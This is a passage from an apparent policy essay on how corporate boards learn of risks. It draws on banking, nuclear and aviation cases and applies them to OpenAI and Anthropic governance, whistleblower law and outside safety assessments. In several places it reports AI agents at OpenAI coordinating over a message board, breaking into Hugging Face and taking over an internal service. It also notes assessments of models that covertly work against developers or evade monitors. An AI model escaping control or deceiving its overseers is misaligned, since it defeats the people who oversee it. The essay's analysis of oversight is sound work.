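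The index mostly measures the officer's status, so the study only indirectly supports having the officer report directly to the board. A well-paid, high-status officer could still tell the directors only what the chief executive approves. The evidence on reporting lines comes mainly from those 85 or so banks.

Well-run banks may have been more likely to choose these structures. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule this out statistically, because nothing had changed some banks' reporting lines for reasons unrelated to how the banks were run. They used data from 2006, so the crisis can't have caused the structures. They also controlled for size, capital, earlier returns and the mix of business, but they couldn't control for the temperament of the people in charge. A cautious chief executive might both welcome a powerful risk officer and avoid bad mortgages.

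Ellul and Yerramilli's long run of data lets them compare each bank with itself in other years, which controls for the bank's permanent traits. But a bank that became more cautious may have strengthened its risk department and cut its risks at about the same time. As Aebi and colleagues point out, a strong risk officer might also have held a bank's returns below those of its rivals during a boom, which is hard to explain to investors. The banks that accepted this risk before 2007 were probably unusual in other ways too.

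Neither study had data on what boards were told. The officers may have protected their banks by informing directors, or by using the authority that came with the reporting line to stop bad trades themselves. The results justify trying a direct reporting line, but don't show how much of the benefit came from better-informed directors.

### When the officer is afraid to report

An officer who reports to the board may be as reluctant to give it bad news as a chief executive is. In an experiment reported in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud. They varied the level of risk and whether the report would go to management or to the board's audit committee. The auditors gave lower assessments when reporting to the committee, and saw more personal danger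 in taking a high assessment to the committee than to management.

This is the opposite of what the direct line is meant to achieve, but the auditors' fear is understandable. Auditors tell managers about possible fraud as part of their daily work, and a manager can explain or fix the problem before anyone else hears of it. Telling the audit committee can look like an accusation against the manager. If the directors react strongly and the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the auditor, unlike the directors, has to keep working with the people they questioned.

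This fear raises how confident an officer must be before warning the board. Suppose an officer thinks a warning is right with probability p. An officer who raises a false alarm loses K in goodwill, budget or promotion, and one who stays silent about a real problem loses L when it comes out. The officer is better off speaking only if p is above K/(K + L). If the two losses are equal, the officer must be at least 50% sure. If management controls the officer's career and K is three times L, the threshold rises to 75%. A board overseeing a dangerous technology would surely want to hear about a 10% chance of a serious problem, but the officer has reason to report it only if L is at least nine times K.

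The experiment recorded what auditors wrote about a hypothetical case, and a real audit head who has worked with the same committee for years may feel safer. The auditors also gave lower assessments rather than staying silent. Still, the experiment fits with the bank results if a reporting line works only when the board also protects the person who reports. Board control over that person's dismissal and pay lowers K. Regular reporting also lowers K, because an officer who sends the committee a list of concerns every month isn't accusing anyone by adding one more.

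### Wells Fargo's dismissed employees

For years, employees in Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for to meet sales targets. The scandal became national news in September 2016, when the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. The bank's independent directors commissioned an investigation and published the results in April 2017.

The Community Bank's risk officer reported to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division and was responsible for its sales. The division's risk staff reported only secondarily to the bank's chief risk officer, and the bank's culture left the heads of its businesses largely free to run them as they liked. The central risk department therefore depended on the Community Bank to report its own problems. Human resources staff, lawyers and investigators all dealt with employees dismissed for sales misconduct,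 but mostly case by case. According to the directors' report, nobody put the cases together in time to see how large the problem was.

Managers didn't list sales practices among the bank's noteworthy risks for the board until 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on them. In May 2015, soon after the city of Los Angeles sued the bank, the board's risk committee heard that 230 employees had lost their jobs. Directors learned only from the September 2016 settlement that the eventual total was about 5,300 over roughly five years. The 230 seem to have come from particular investigations, so the number may have been accurate for those cases, but it was about 4% of the final total.

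The directors' report concluded that Tolstedt and the division's risk officer had kept the number of dismissals from the board. Tolstedt had declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the report, saying that a full examination of the facts would lead to a different conclusion. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, over a May 2015 memo that left out how many employees had been dismissed or had resigned during investigations. The risk officer contested the charges a bank regulator later brought against her.

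John Stumpf, the chief executive, knew that the division dismissed about 1% of its employees for such misconduct each year, and took this as a sign that the other 99% were behaving well. In a division of roughly 100,000 people, that was about 1,000 dismissals a year. A risk officer with a direct line to the committee could have sent it the annual totals without asking Tolstedt or Stumpf to interpret them.

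But Wells Fargo's chief auditor already reported directly to the board's audit committee, and this didn't help much. His department generally judged the controls on sales misconduct to be effective, which reassured the directors, but their report later found that the department had not looked into why so many employees were breaking the rules. After the scandal, the bank dealt with the more obvious weakness by moving the divisions' risk staff under the central risk department.

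### Peach Bottom

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up their own outside reviewer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, often on loan from other utilities, visit each plant and give its management a confidential report. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO dealt with Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by its part-owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company.

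INPO had been criticising Peach Bottom for years, but the plant's managers had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO thought the company's recovery plan was inadequate, because the problems extended beyond the operators to senior management. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, told the chief executive this in a scathing letter, and INPO also took its criticism to the company's directors.

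The company's president resigned and its chief executive took early retirement within months. Their successors reorganised the nuclear business, and the regulator allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

An employee who told the board that the chief executive was the problem probably couldn't have kept working at the company. INPO could say so because Philadelphia Electric couldn't fire it and paid only a fraction of its costs. INPO also knew how dozens of other plants were run, so directors couldn't easily dismiss its opinion as one person's grievance.

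INPO deserves only part of the credit. By January 1988 the plant had been idle for nine months, the company was losing money on it, and only the regulator could let it reopen, so the directors had strong reasons to replace their executives whatever INPO told them. INPO's findings had little effect in the years when the plant was running and they went only to management. An AI company's board might receive an equally damning report without such pressure, while its product is selling well and no regulator has shut it down.

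### Who the safety heads answer to

OpenAI's main internal reviewer, the Safety Advisory Group, answers to the people it reviews. It makes recommendations to leadership (OpenAI, 2025), and leadership appoints its members. OpenAI's published rules don't describe a safety officer whom the SSC hires, or whom executives can't dismiss without the SSC's agreement.

Even the group's existing role is less secure than it looks. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, the Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Governance Framework, which exposes OpenAI to penalties in California, doesn't assign it that job. The campaign also noted that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face break-in. If he had reported directly to the SSC, he could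 have told it why he was leaving, and the committee would have been entitled to ask. The committee may have asked anyway, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, its responsible scaling officer, who is responsible for its safety policy. A co-founder has less to fear from a chief executive than an ordinary employee does. But he also has a lot of money and reputation at stake in the models he judges, so he may want a release as much as the chief executive does. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its chief operating officer co-chaired its main internal safety council, so the council is a review by executives and doesn't give Alphabet's directors a way to get safety information without going through them.

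Reporting directly to the board also does little good if nobody there has time to read the reports, and the SSC's members are part-time and have no known staff. OpenAI's agreements with the two states require the company to give the nonprofit the resources and people it reasonably needs. But the only hires Not For Private Gain could find were for grantmaking and general operations, and in September 2026 the nonprofit still had no chief executive. The campaign wants OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's money, staff and access to the company's technology. Two or three analysts who worked only for the committee could read the incident logs between meetings, and hiring them is probably the cheapest improvement available to it.

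### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI brought in outside reviewers who share some features with INPO. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sam Altman had promised in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the announcements to show that the organisations' tasks and terms differ a good deal.

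| Assessor | What it examines | Terms that affect what directors might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
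| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with the full findings going to the SSC |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

At least one of the assessors, Transluce, can take disputes about access, redactions or other conditions to the SSC. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the committee. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can approach the committee directly.

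The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally, like the research prototype in the Hugging Face incident, because the company's published promises to its directors barely cover them. Transluce may study at least one such model but can't publish the results, so the committee may learn things from Transluce that the public never will.

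Transluce is accepting computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no other payment. OpenAI approves the staff who come in and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Both say they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled, so Transluce has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Transluce has promised to report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A director could use the refusals as a guide to what management wants to keep from outsiders, although some refusals will have ordinary security reasons.

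Six weeks is also short. If OpenAI's incidents continue at the rate it disclosed in September, about 1.5 a quarter, there is a 50% chance that none will happen during the visit. It helps that Transluce can read records of earlier runs. Its announcement doesn't describe a quick way to report an alarming discovery in the second week to the committee, as distinct from a dispute about conditions.

### What the critics say

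Many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that outside researchers need interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but agreed that it had not kept the promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access wasn't comparable to an employee's.

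OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

If an employee outside that list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's board learned of the unreviewed GPT-4 test in India in December 2022 because an employee stopped a director in passing. An employee with similar news today could not have that conversation with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

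Limiting what an assessor can see harms a board more than limiting what the assessor can publish. Directors who receive the full report can still read a paragraph that OpenAI removes from the public version, but the assessor can't write that paragraph without access to the relevant records.

A dispute about this broke out in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale's researchers sided with Apollo, arguing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too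 little to test the claims it had given Apollo to assess.

Apollo had already said that the terms didn't meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead partly because it had secured the right to explain the pilot's limits in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. Meinke's complaint shows why Apollo wanted that right. Neither news report mentions the SSC, so it isn't clear whether Apollo raised the complaint with the committee before going public, or whether the committee has a view on it.

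Under the present terms, OpenAI's management decides which assessors come in and which records they see, and the SSC hears from the assessors afterwards. Instead of waiting for disputes to reach it, the SSC could choose the assessors and approve the scope of their work itself. Executives who denied access would then be refusing the board, which would be much harder to defend.

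## Meetings without executives and confidential channels for staff

Even an officer who reports to the board may say little while the chief executive is in the room. Directors can meet without executives, and companies can let employees raise concerns in confidence. Listed American companies must do both, but their confidential channels need only cover accounting and auditing. California now requires the largest AI developers to provide a channel for safety concerns.

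### Executive sessions

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires the non-management directors of listed companies to meet without management at "regularly scheduled sessions", according to CCBJ's *NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements Finalized*. NACD's *Director Essentials* (2024), guidance from an American association of directors, says this means at least once a year and that Nasdaq requires at least two sessions. Some companies exceed the NYSE minimum. BJ's Wholesale Club's *Board of Directors* describes private sessions of the independent directors at least twice a year, led by one of them. If directors met alone only in a crisis, calling a session would suggest that they had lost confidence in management.

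OpenAI and Anthropic would have to follow these rules only once their shares traded on one of the exchanges. The NYSE (2026) exempts a company from having a mostly independent board if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, but the company must still hold executive sessions (Perkins Coie, *Public Company Handbook*). Only Sam Altman would have to leave the room at OpenAI, while both Dario and Daniela Amodei would have to leave at Anthropic. Because Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's board, another director would have to lead the session there.

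Directors often meet without executives right after an ordinary board meeting. They can ask one another whether they believed what they had just heard, then call in officers one at a time. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026, days after responders discovered the takeover of an internal service. Directors who wanted to know why could ask the head of security what the responders had found and who approved the restart, then ask the head of research the same questions. Any differences between the answers would show directors what to investigate, though matching answers wouldn't prove the account true. In 2023, the outside directors could have privately asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, about GPT-4 Turbo instead of relying on other executives' screenshots.

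Suppose three officers know something that the chief executive left out, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it when questioned alone. The chance that at least one does is 66%. That is enough to make the chief executive disclose it if exposure would harm them as much as secrecy would benefit them. But if the three agree beforehand on what to say, the chance could fall back to 30%.

That argument gives a reason to expect executive sessions to help, but neither it nor the NYSE's stated aim of making directors a more effective check on management is evidence that they do. The benefits of these sessions are not well established and are hard to measure, because nearly every listed company has to hold them and directors keep few records of them. In related research, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin found that outside directors seemed to become less well informed as boards moved more of their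 meetings into committees without executives. Executive sessions may not do the same harm, because a short session after a full meeting takes up less of the time that directors would otherwise spend with executives.

Directors also can't discuss something none of them has heard about. If OpenAI's SSC had met without executives on 1 July 2026, it could have discussed the agents' message board only if a member already knew about it. Questioning senior officers might not have helped, because OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it either. Some staff did know, but part-time directors would have had little reason to call them in.

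### How a report reaches an audit committee

A confidential channel lets employees contact the board without an invitation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's audit committee to set up procedures for employees to submit confidential, anonymous concerns about questionable accounting or auditing.

The audit committee decides how the confidential channel works. Typically, an employee phones a hotline or fills in a web form run by an outside firm. The firm passes on the report without the employee's name and gives the employee a case number, so that investigators can ask further questions. Someone at the company, often a lawyer or compliance officer, then sorts the reports. Those about accounting should go to the audit committee, while management usually handles the rest. If an employee reported through this system that a model had escaped, the Act wouldn't require anyone to tell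 the committee.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports made at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems. Only 0.7% of the reports, or roughly 14,000, were about accounting and finance, the subject for which the Act requires a channel. More than half were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 15.7% were about unethical business practices, and 8.1% were about workplace safety.

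Companies that received more reports from staff later faced fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller. The number of reports depends on how willing staff are to speak as well as on how many problems a company has, and management can often fix a problem cheaply if it hears about it early.

Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 20 of them, while another has 120 problems and its staff report 72. If one in ten unreported problems leads to a lawsuit, but only one in fifty reported problems does, the first company can expect about eight lawsuits and the second about six, even though the second has more problems and more than three times as many reports.

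The data don't fully support Stubben and Welch's (2018) conclusion, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, that a high number of reports shows management trying to get ahead of problems. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), they write that companies that use their reporting systems more are typically older and more profitable, so good management may explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. The statistical analysis controls for related differences between companies, but it can't rule this out. It also measures what employees told the company, not what the company told its directors, so a company could avoid many lawsuits through internal reporting while its board heard almost nothing.

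Some companies have a hotline that hardly anyone uses. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many leadership teams aimed for zero reports, which is easy to achieve by not telling staff the hotline exists. In a 2014 survey cited in their article, nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. Managers may worry that a report will become evidence in court, or that underperforming employees will file complaints to protect their jobs. A director who sees an empty hotline log should find out whether staff know about the hotline and trust it.

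### California's channel for AI safety concerns

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, extends the idea to AI. It requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue over $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model above a set level of computing power. The company must send anyone who makes a report a monthly update on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

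If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, SB 53 doesn't require the company to share it with that person. The company must still share it with the other officers and directors, so a report that the chief executive had hidden a test result should reach the other directors. But the law doesn't forbid sharing the report with the accused. The law also doesn't specify who must run the channel, so the person who opens the reports may work for the chief executive. A report that criticises the chief executive's decision without alleging wrongdoing goes to the chief executive as well as the board.

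LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, calls the quarterly delivery the channel's most important feature. The delivery gives directors a regular source of information that doesn't depend on an executive choosing to speak, but it can be slow. If it was equally likely to fall on any day of the quarter, a report filed when an OpenAI team saw the message board on 26 May would have had about a 50% chance of reaching directors before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. A report filed after the alert of 27 June would have had a 15% chance. The employee who filed the report could receive a monthly update before the directors had heard anything.

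SB 53 might not have covered either report. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Agents exchanging messages could be an early sign of such a risk, but a responder dealing with a noisy test might reasonably not have thought so. Also, only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can use the channel for catastrophic risks. LawAI says this group might be a few safety specialists or anyone who works on information security, and that courts may have to decide. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities, have no right to use the channel. Companies must separately report the gravest incidents to the state.

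An employee can use the channel to file a report in good faith, but SB 53 forbids retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation was real. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but weakly supported suspicion could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under this part of the law if the company punished them. Boards often need to hear about such suspicions early.

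The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. An employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it had an anonymous "integrity hotline". In a letter to the company, published by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI requires its suppliers to protect whistleblowers. They asked whether OpenAI does the same and to whom its channels report. A hotline is more useful to directors if it reports to the SSC rather than to the chief executive's staff.

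Under SB 53, the reports go to the developer's own directors, not to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but Zico Kolter's information rights as the committee's chair should let him see them.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

News broke at the start of October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. The table combines the letter with their posts, as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

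| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and OpenAI was still writing its policies at the time |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from materials |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

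Korbak said he was given his reason verbally, without details of what he had said or when. The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press. Korbak and colleagues wrote that rumours inside the company included allegations about "a shared board-level memo", and that OpenAI had never raised these allegations with them.

OpenAI disputes their account, saying that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they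 had broken and how it protects employees who raise concerns.

Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling technical secrets, and it may have evidence that it can't release without exposing them or breaching the researchers' privacy. The directors are better placed to settle at least one point. According to the letter, Balesni discussed his work on industry-wide commitments with board members and senior executives, and understood that they supported it. Those board members know whether that is true, and the SSC could ask them in an executive session.

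The case also isn't a clear test of OpenAI's internal channels, because the letter doesn't describe a report through the hotline and the reasons given to Korbak and Balesni concern contact with outsiders. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said California law protects employees who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations, and he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers.

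The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. The third request included clear rules on how employees may work with those groups. The researchers also asked for the letter to circulate widely inside the company.

In its memo, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The SSC doesn't appear to have replied publicly, though it may have replied privately. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors' access. It did neither openly, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors, but the assessors got much less access than Altman had promised.

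### What fear does to a channel

The researchers wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They aren't neutral, but their claim is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them, because employees who don't know the reasons can't tell what might get them dismissed too. Wang warned those still at OpenAI that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

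A little fear among employees can greatly reduce what directors hear. Suppose ten employees know about a problem and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 65%. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 3%, the chance of any report falls to 26%. If only three people know, it falls from 27% to 9%. So fear is most damaging when few people know about a problem, which is also when an executive has the best chance of keeping it quiet.

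Anonymity also helps less in those cases. If one of five responders to an alert reports it, management has only five people to suspect, and the wording may identify the author. People therefore have to trust whoever receives the report. FH Graubünden's *Whistleblowing Report 2021* (2021) found that potential whistleblowers use a reporting system only if they trust the people running it and think they can change something.

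Some AI researchers have much less to fear. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after researchers have enormous leverage over their employers because so few people can do their work. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. But an engineer on call at night, who may be the first to see a problem, probably has less bargaining power than a famous scientist.

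The dismissals could even increase internal reporting, if staff conclude that it is safe but talking to outsiders is dangerous. OpenAI's directors could look for an increase in the reports they receive each quarter. A fall after October would be hard to interpret, because staff might have seen fewer problems or become more afraid to report them. An anonymous survey asking staff whether they had seen a problem and not reported it would help directors tell which explanation was right.

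The SSC could also reduce staff's fear of dismissal by examining the evidence behind the three dismissals, interviewing the researchers, and telling staff whether it agreed with the decision, without disclosing anything confidential. OpenAI could require the committee's consent before dismissing anyone who had recently reported a safety concern. This would protect some people who deserved to lose their jobs, at least for a few weeks. But a responder deciding whether to report an alert would know that any executives embarrassed by the report could not dismiss them without that consent.

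## Legal duties that make silence costly

An employee who uses a confidential channel takes a personal risk to tell directors something that executives should have told them. The law can shift some of that burden by requiring directors to set up a system for hearing about dangers, officers to pass warnings up, or the company to inform a government agency, from which the board might learn the facts anyway. In the United States, the first two duties come mainly from the courts of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI Group are incorporated.

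### The duty to set up a reporting system

For decades, Delaware law protected directors who didn't know about wrongdoing at their companies. A 1963 decision held that, unless directors had cause for suspicion, they had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" to uncover it. An executive who kept quiet therefore also protected the directors from lawsuits. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) describes how this changed in 1996, when Chancellor William Allen wrote in a case about the company Caremark that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system brings timely, accurate information to senior managers and the board.

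Shareholders can now bring a "Caremark claim" by alleging either that the directors never set up a reporting system or that they consciously ignored the information it produced. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knowingly neglected their duty and weren't just careless. The shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so the company receives any money they win. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so shareholders must first persuade a judge that the directors can't make that decision impartially.

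Three decisions show what this duty now requires. In each, the judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, and so assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true.

### Blue Bell's ice cream

Three people died in 2015 after eating ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria. The manufacturer, Blue Bell Creameries, recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its staff. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) described what a shareholder had pieced together from the company's records. Regulators had been finding problems at its plants since 2009 and had reported some of them directly to the chief executive, Paul Kruse. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014.

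The minutes of the 2014 board meetings don't mention listeria, though they record that an outside sanitation audit "went well". On 19 February 2015, six days after Texas officials notified the company of positive listeria tests in its products, the board met and again didn't discuss listeria. It first discussed the problem on 25 February, two days after a limited recall began.

Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule about which reports management had to deliver. The directors argued that government inspectors visited regularly and gave management the results, and that management regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine held that neither was a board-level system. Managers at any company will mention some operational matter at every meeting, and Blue Bell's managers chose what to mention.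 A board must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to hear about the company's central risks.

This ruling makes it harder for executives to withhold information in the most convenient way, by not reporting it. Directors who expect a food safety report every quarter will notice when it doesn't come.

Blue Bell also does not fit well with the theory that executives confide in friendly boards. According to the complaint, most of the directors were long-serving employees or otherwise loyal to the Kruse family. When the board voted in 2016 to remove Kruse as chairman, he threatened to resign as chief executive, and the directors reversed the vote. Yet on the facts alleged, even this very friendly board heard only good news. Kruse may have thought the directors had no useful advice to give about bacteria.

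### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that pushed the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was tilted too far up. The sensor was prone to false readings. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The company's main internal body for safety concerns, run by middle managers, had no link to the board, and employees' warnings about the factory never reached the directors. *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) recounts that, according to three people who were present, none of the directors asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design was safe when they approved the 737 MAX in 2011.

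Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to the directors about the 2018 crash a week after it happened. He told them the aircraft was safe and didn't mention the software. Eight days later, a director forwarded him a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. Muilenburg then sent the board a memo calling the article "categorically false". He later invited the directors to an "optional" telephone briefing. Management's talking points for the call explained the software, but nobody took minutes, so there is no record of what the directors heard.

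On these facts, the directors received much of their information late, incomplete, or from newspapers. Some of it may never have reached Muilenburg either. He later said that with better information "we would have grounded right after the first accident". But soon after that crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the software would cause a fatal accident every two to three years unless Boeing changed it, and Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. In February 2019, two weeks before the second crash, the board put off any investigation of its own.

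Zurn ruled that the shareholders could pursue claims against the directors both for having no system to report on aircraft safety and for ignoring the first crash as a warning sign. She dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue it. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to reform its board.

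### McDonald's and the duties of officers

The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings put the burden mainly on directors, who in both cases knew less than their executives. In the McDonald's case, the court considered whether executives have their own duty to speak. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Fairhurst argued that officers had no duty of oversight under Delaware law and that, even if they did, the allegations against him were insufficient.

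Laster decided in January 2023 that officers have this duty. They must try in good faith to gather the information they need in their own area, and must deal with warning signs or report them upward. They may also have to report an especially serious warning sign outside their area. Laster reasoned that part-time directors meet only a few times a year and can monitor only what officers bring them, so the directors' duty to be informed means little unless officers must inform them.

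At an AI company, a head of safety who knowingly concealed an alarming test result could therefore be liable. But an officer can meet the duty by telling a more senior officer, which leaves the chief executive in control of what the board hears. An officer can also meet it by dealing with the problem. A chief executive who learns that a model has escaped its test environment, and has the flaw fixed that afternoon, has arguably done what the law requires without telling any director. Executives have the most reason to withhold minor, internal incidents that are already fixed.

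The ruling also had less effect on Fairhurst than the headlines suggested. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Dismisses Director Oversight Claims Related to Mission Critical Risk* reports that the court dismissed the whole case five weeks later, including the claim against him. The records showed that the McDonald's board had responded to the warnings, so the directors were unlikely to be liable and could decide whether to sue him.

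Shareholders can therefore usually enforce an officer's duty only when the board is too compromised to do it. The claim against Kruse survived because so many of Blue Bell's directors were close to his family. When directors are independent, they decide whether to punish an executive for withholding information, so their willingness to oppose the executive matters as much as it did before the ruling.

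### How hard these claims are to win

Delaware's judges have repeatedly called the Caremark claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Directors can avoid liability even when their company pays a large fine or its products kill people, if they tried to set up a reasonable system and didn't knowingly ignore its warnings. An executive who honestly misjudged an incident as trivial hasn't acted in bad faith either.

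Boeing's shareholders sued again after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet in January 2024. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case in August 2026 because the board had received extensive reports on manufacturing risks and none of them indicated continuing violations of the law or an impending disaster. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

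The duty also protects fewer people than an AI company could harm. Only shareholders can bring the claim, and they recover the company's losses. Someone injured by a model would need a different legal claim. Anthropic's planned share offering would at least create many more shareholders who could sue.

### Whether Boeing's reforms worked

After the second crash, Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee and an internal safety organisation through which employees' complaints could reach directors. The settlement added to these changes by requiring at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, regular reports to the board and the committee, and different people as chair and chief executive.

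In 2018, Boeing's directors waited a week for an email about a crash that killed 189 people. The flow of information has since changed a great deal. According to Zurn, the directors discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting in the period at issue, and the committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Boeing now aims to tell the board or the committee about a significant safety incident within 24 hours, or as soon as is practicable. None of the AI companies' published promises to their boards includes such a deadline.

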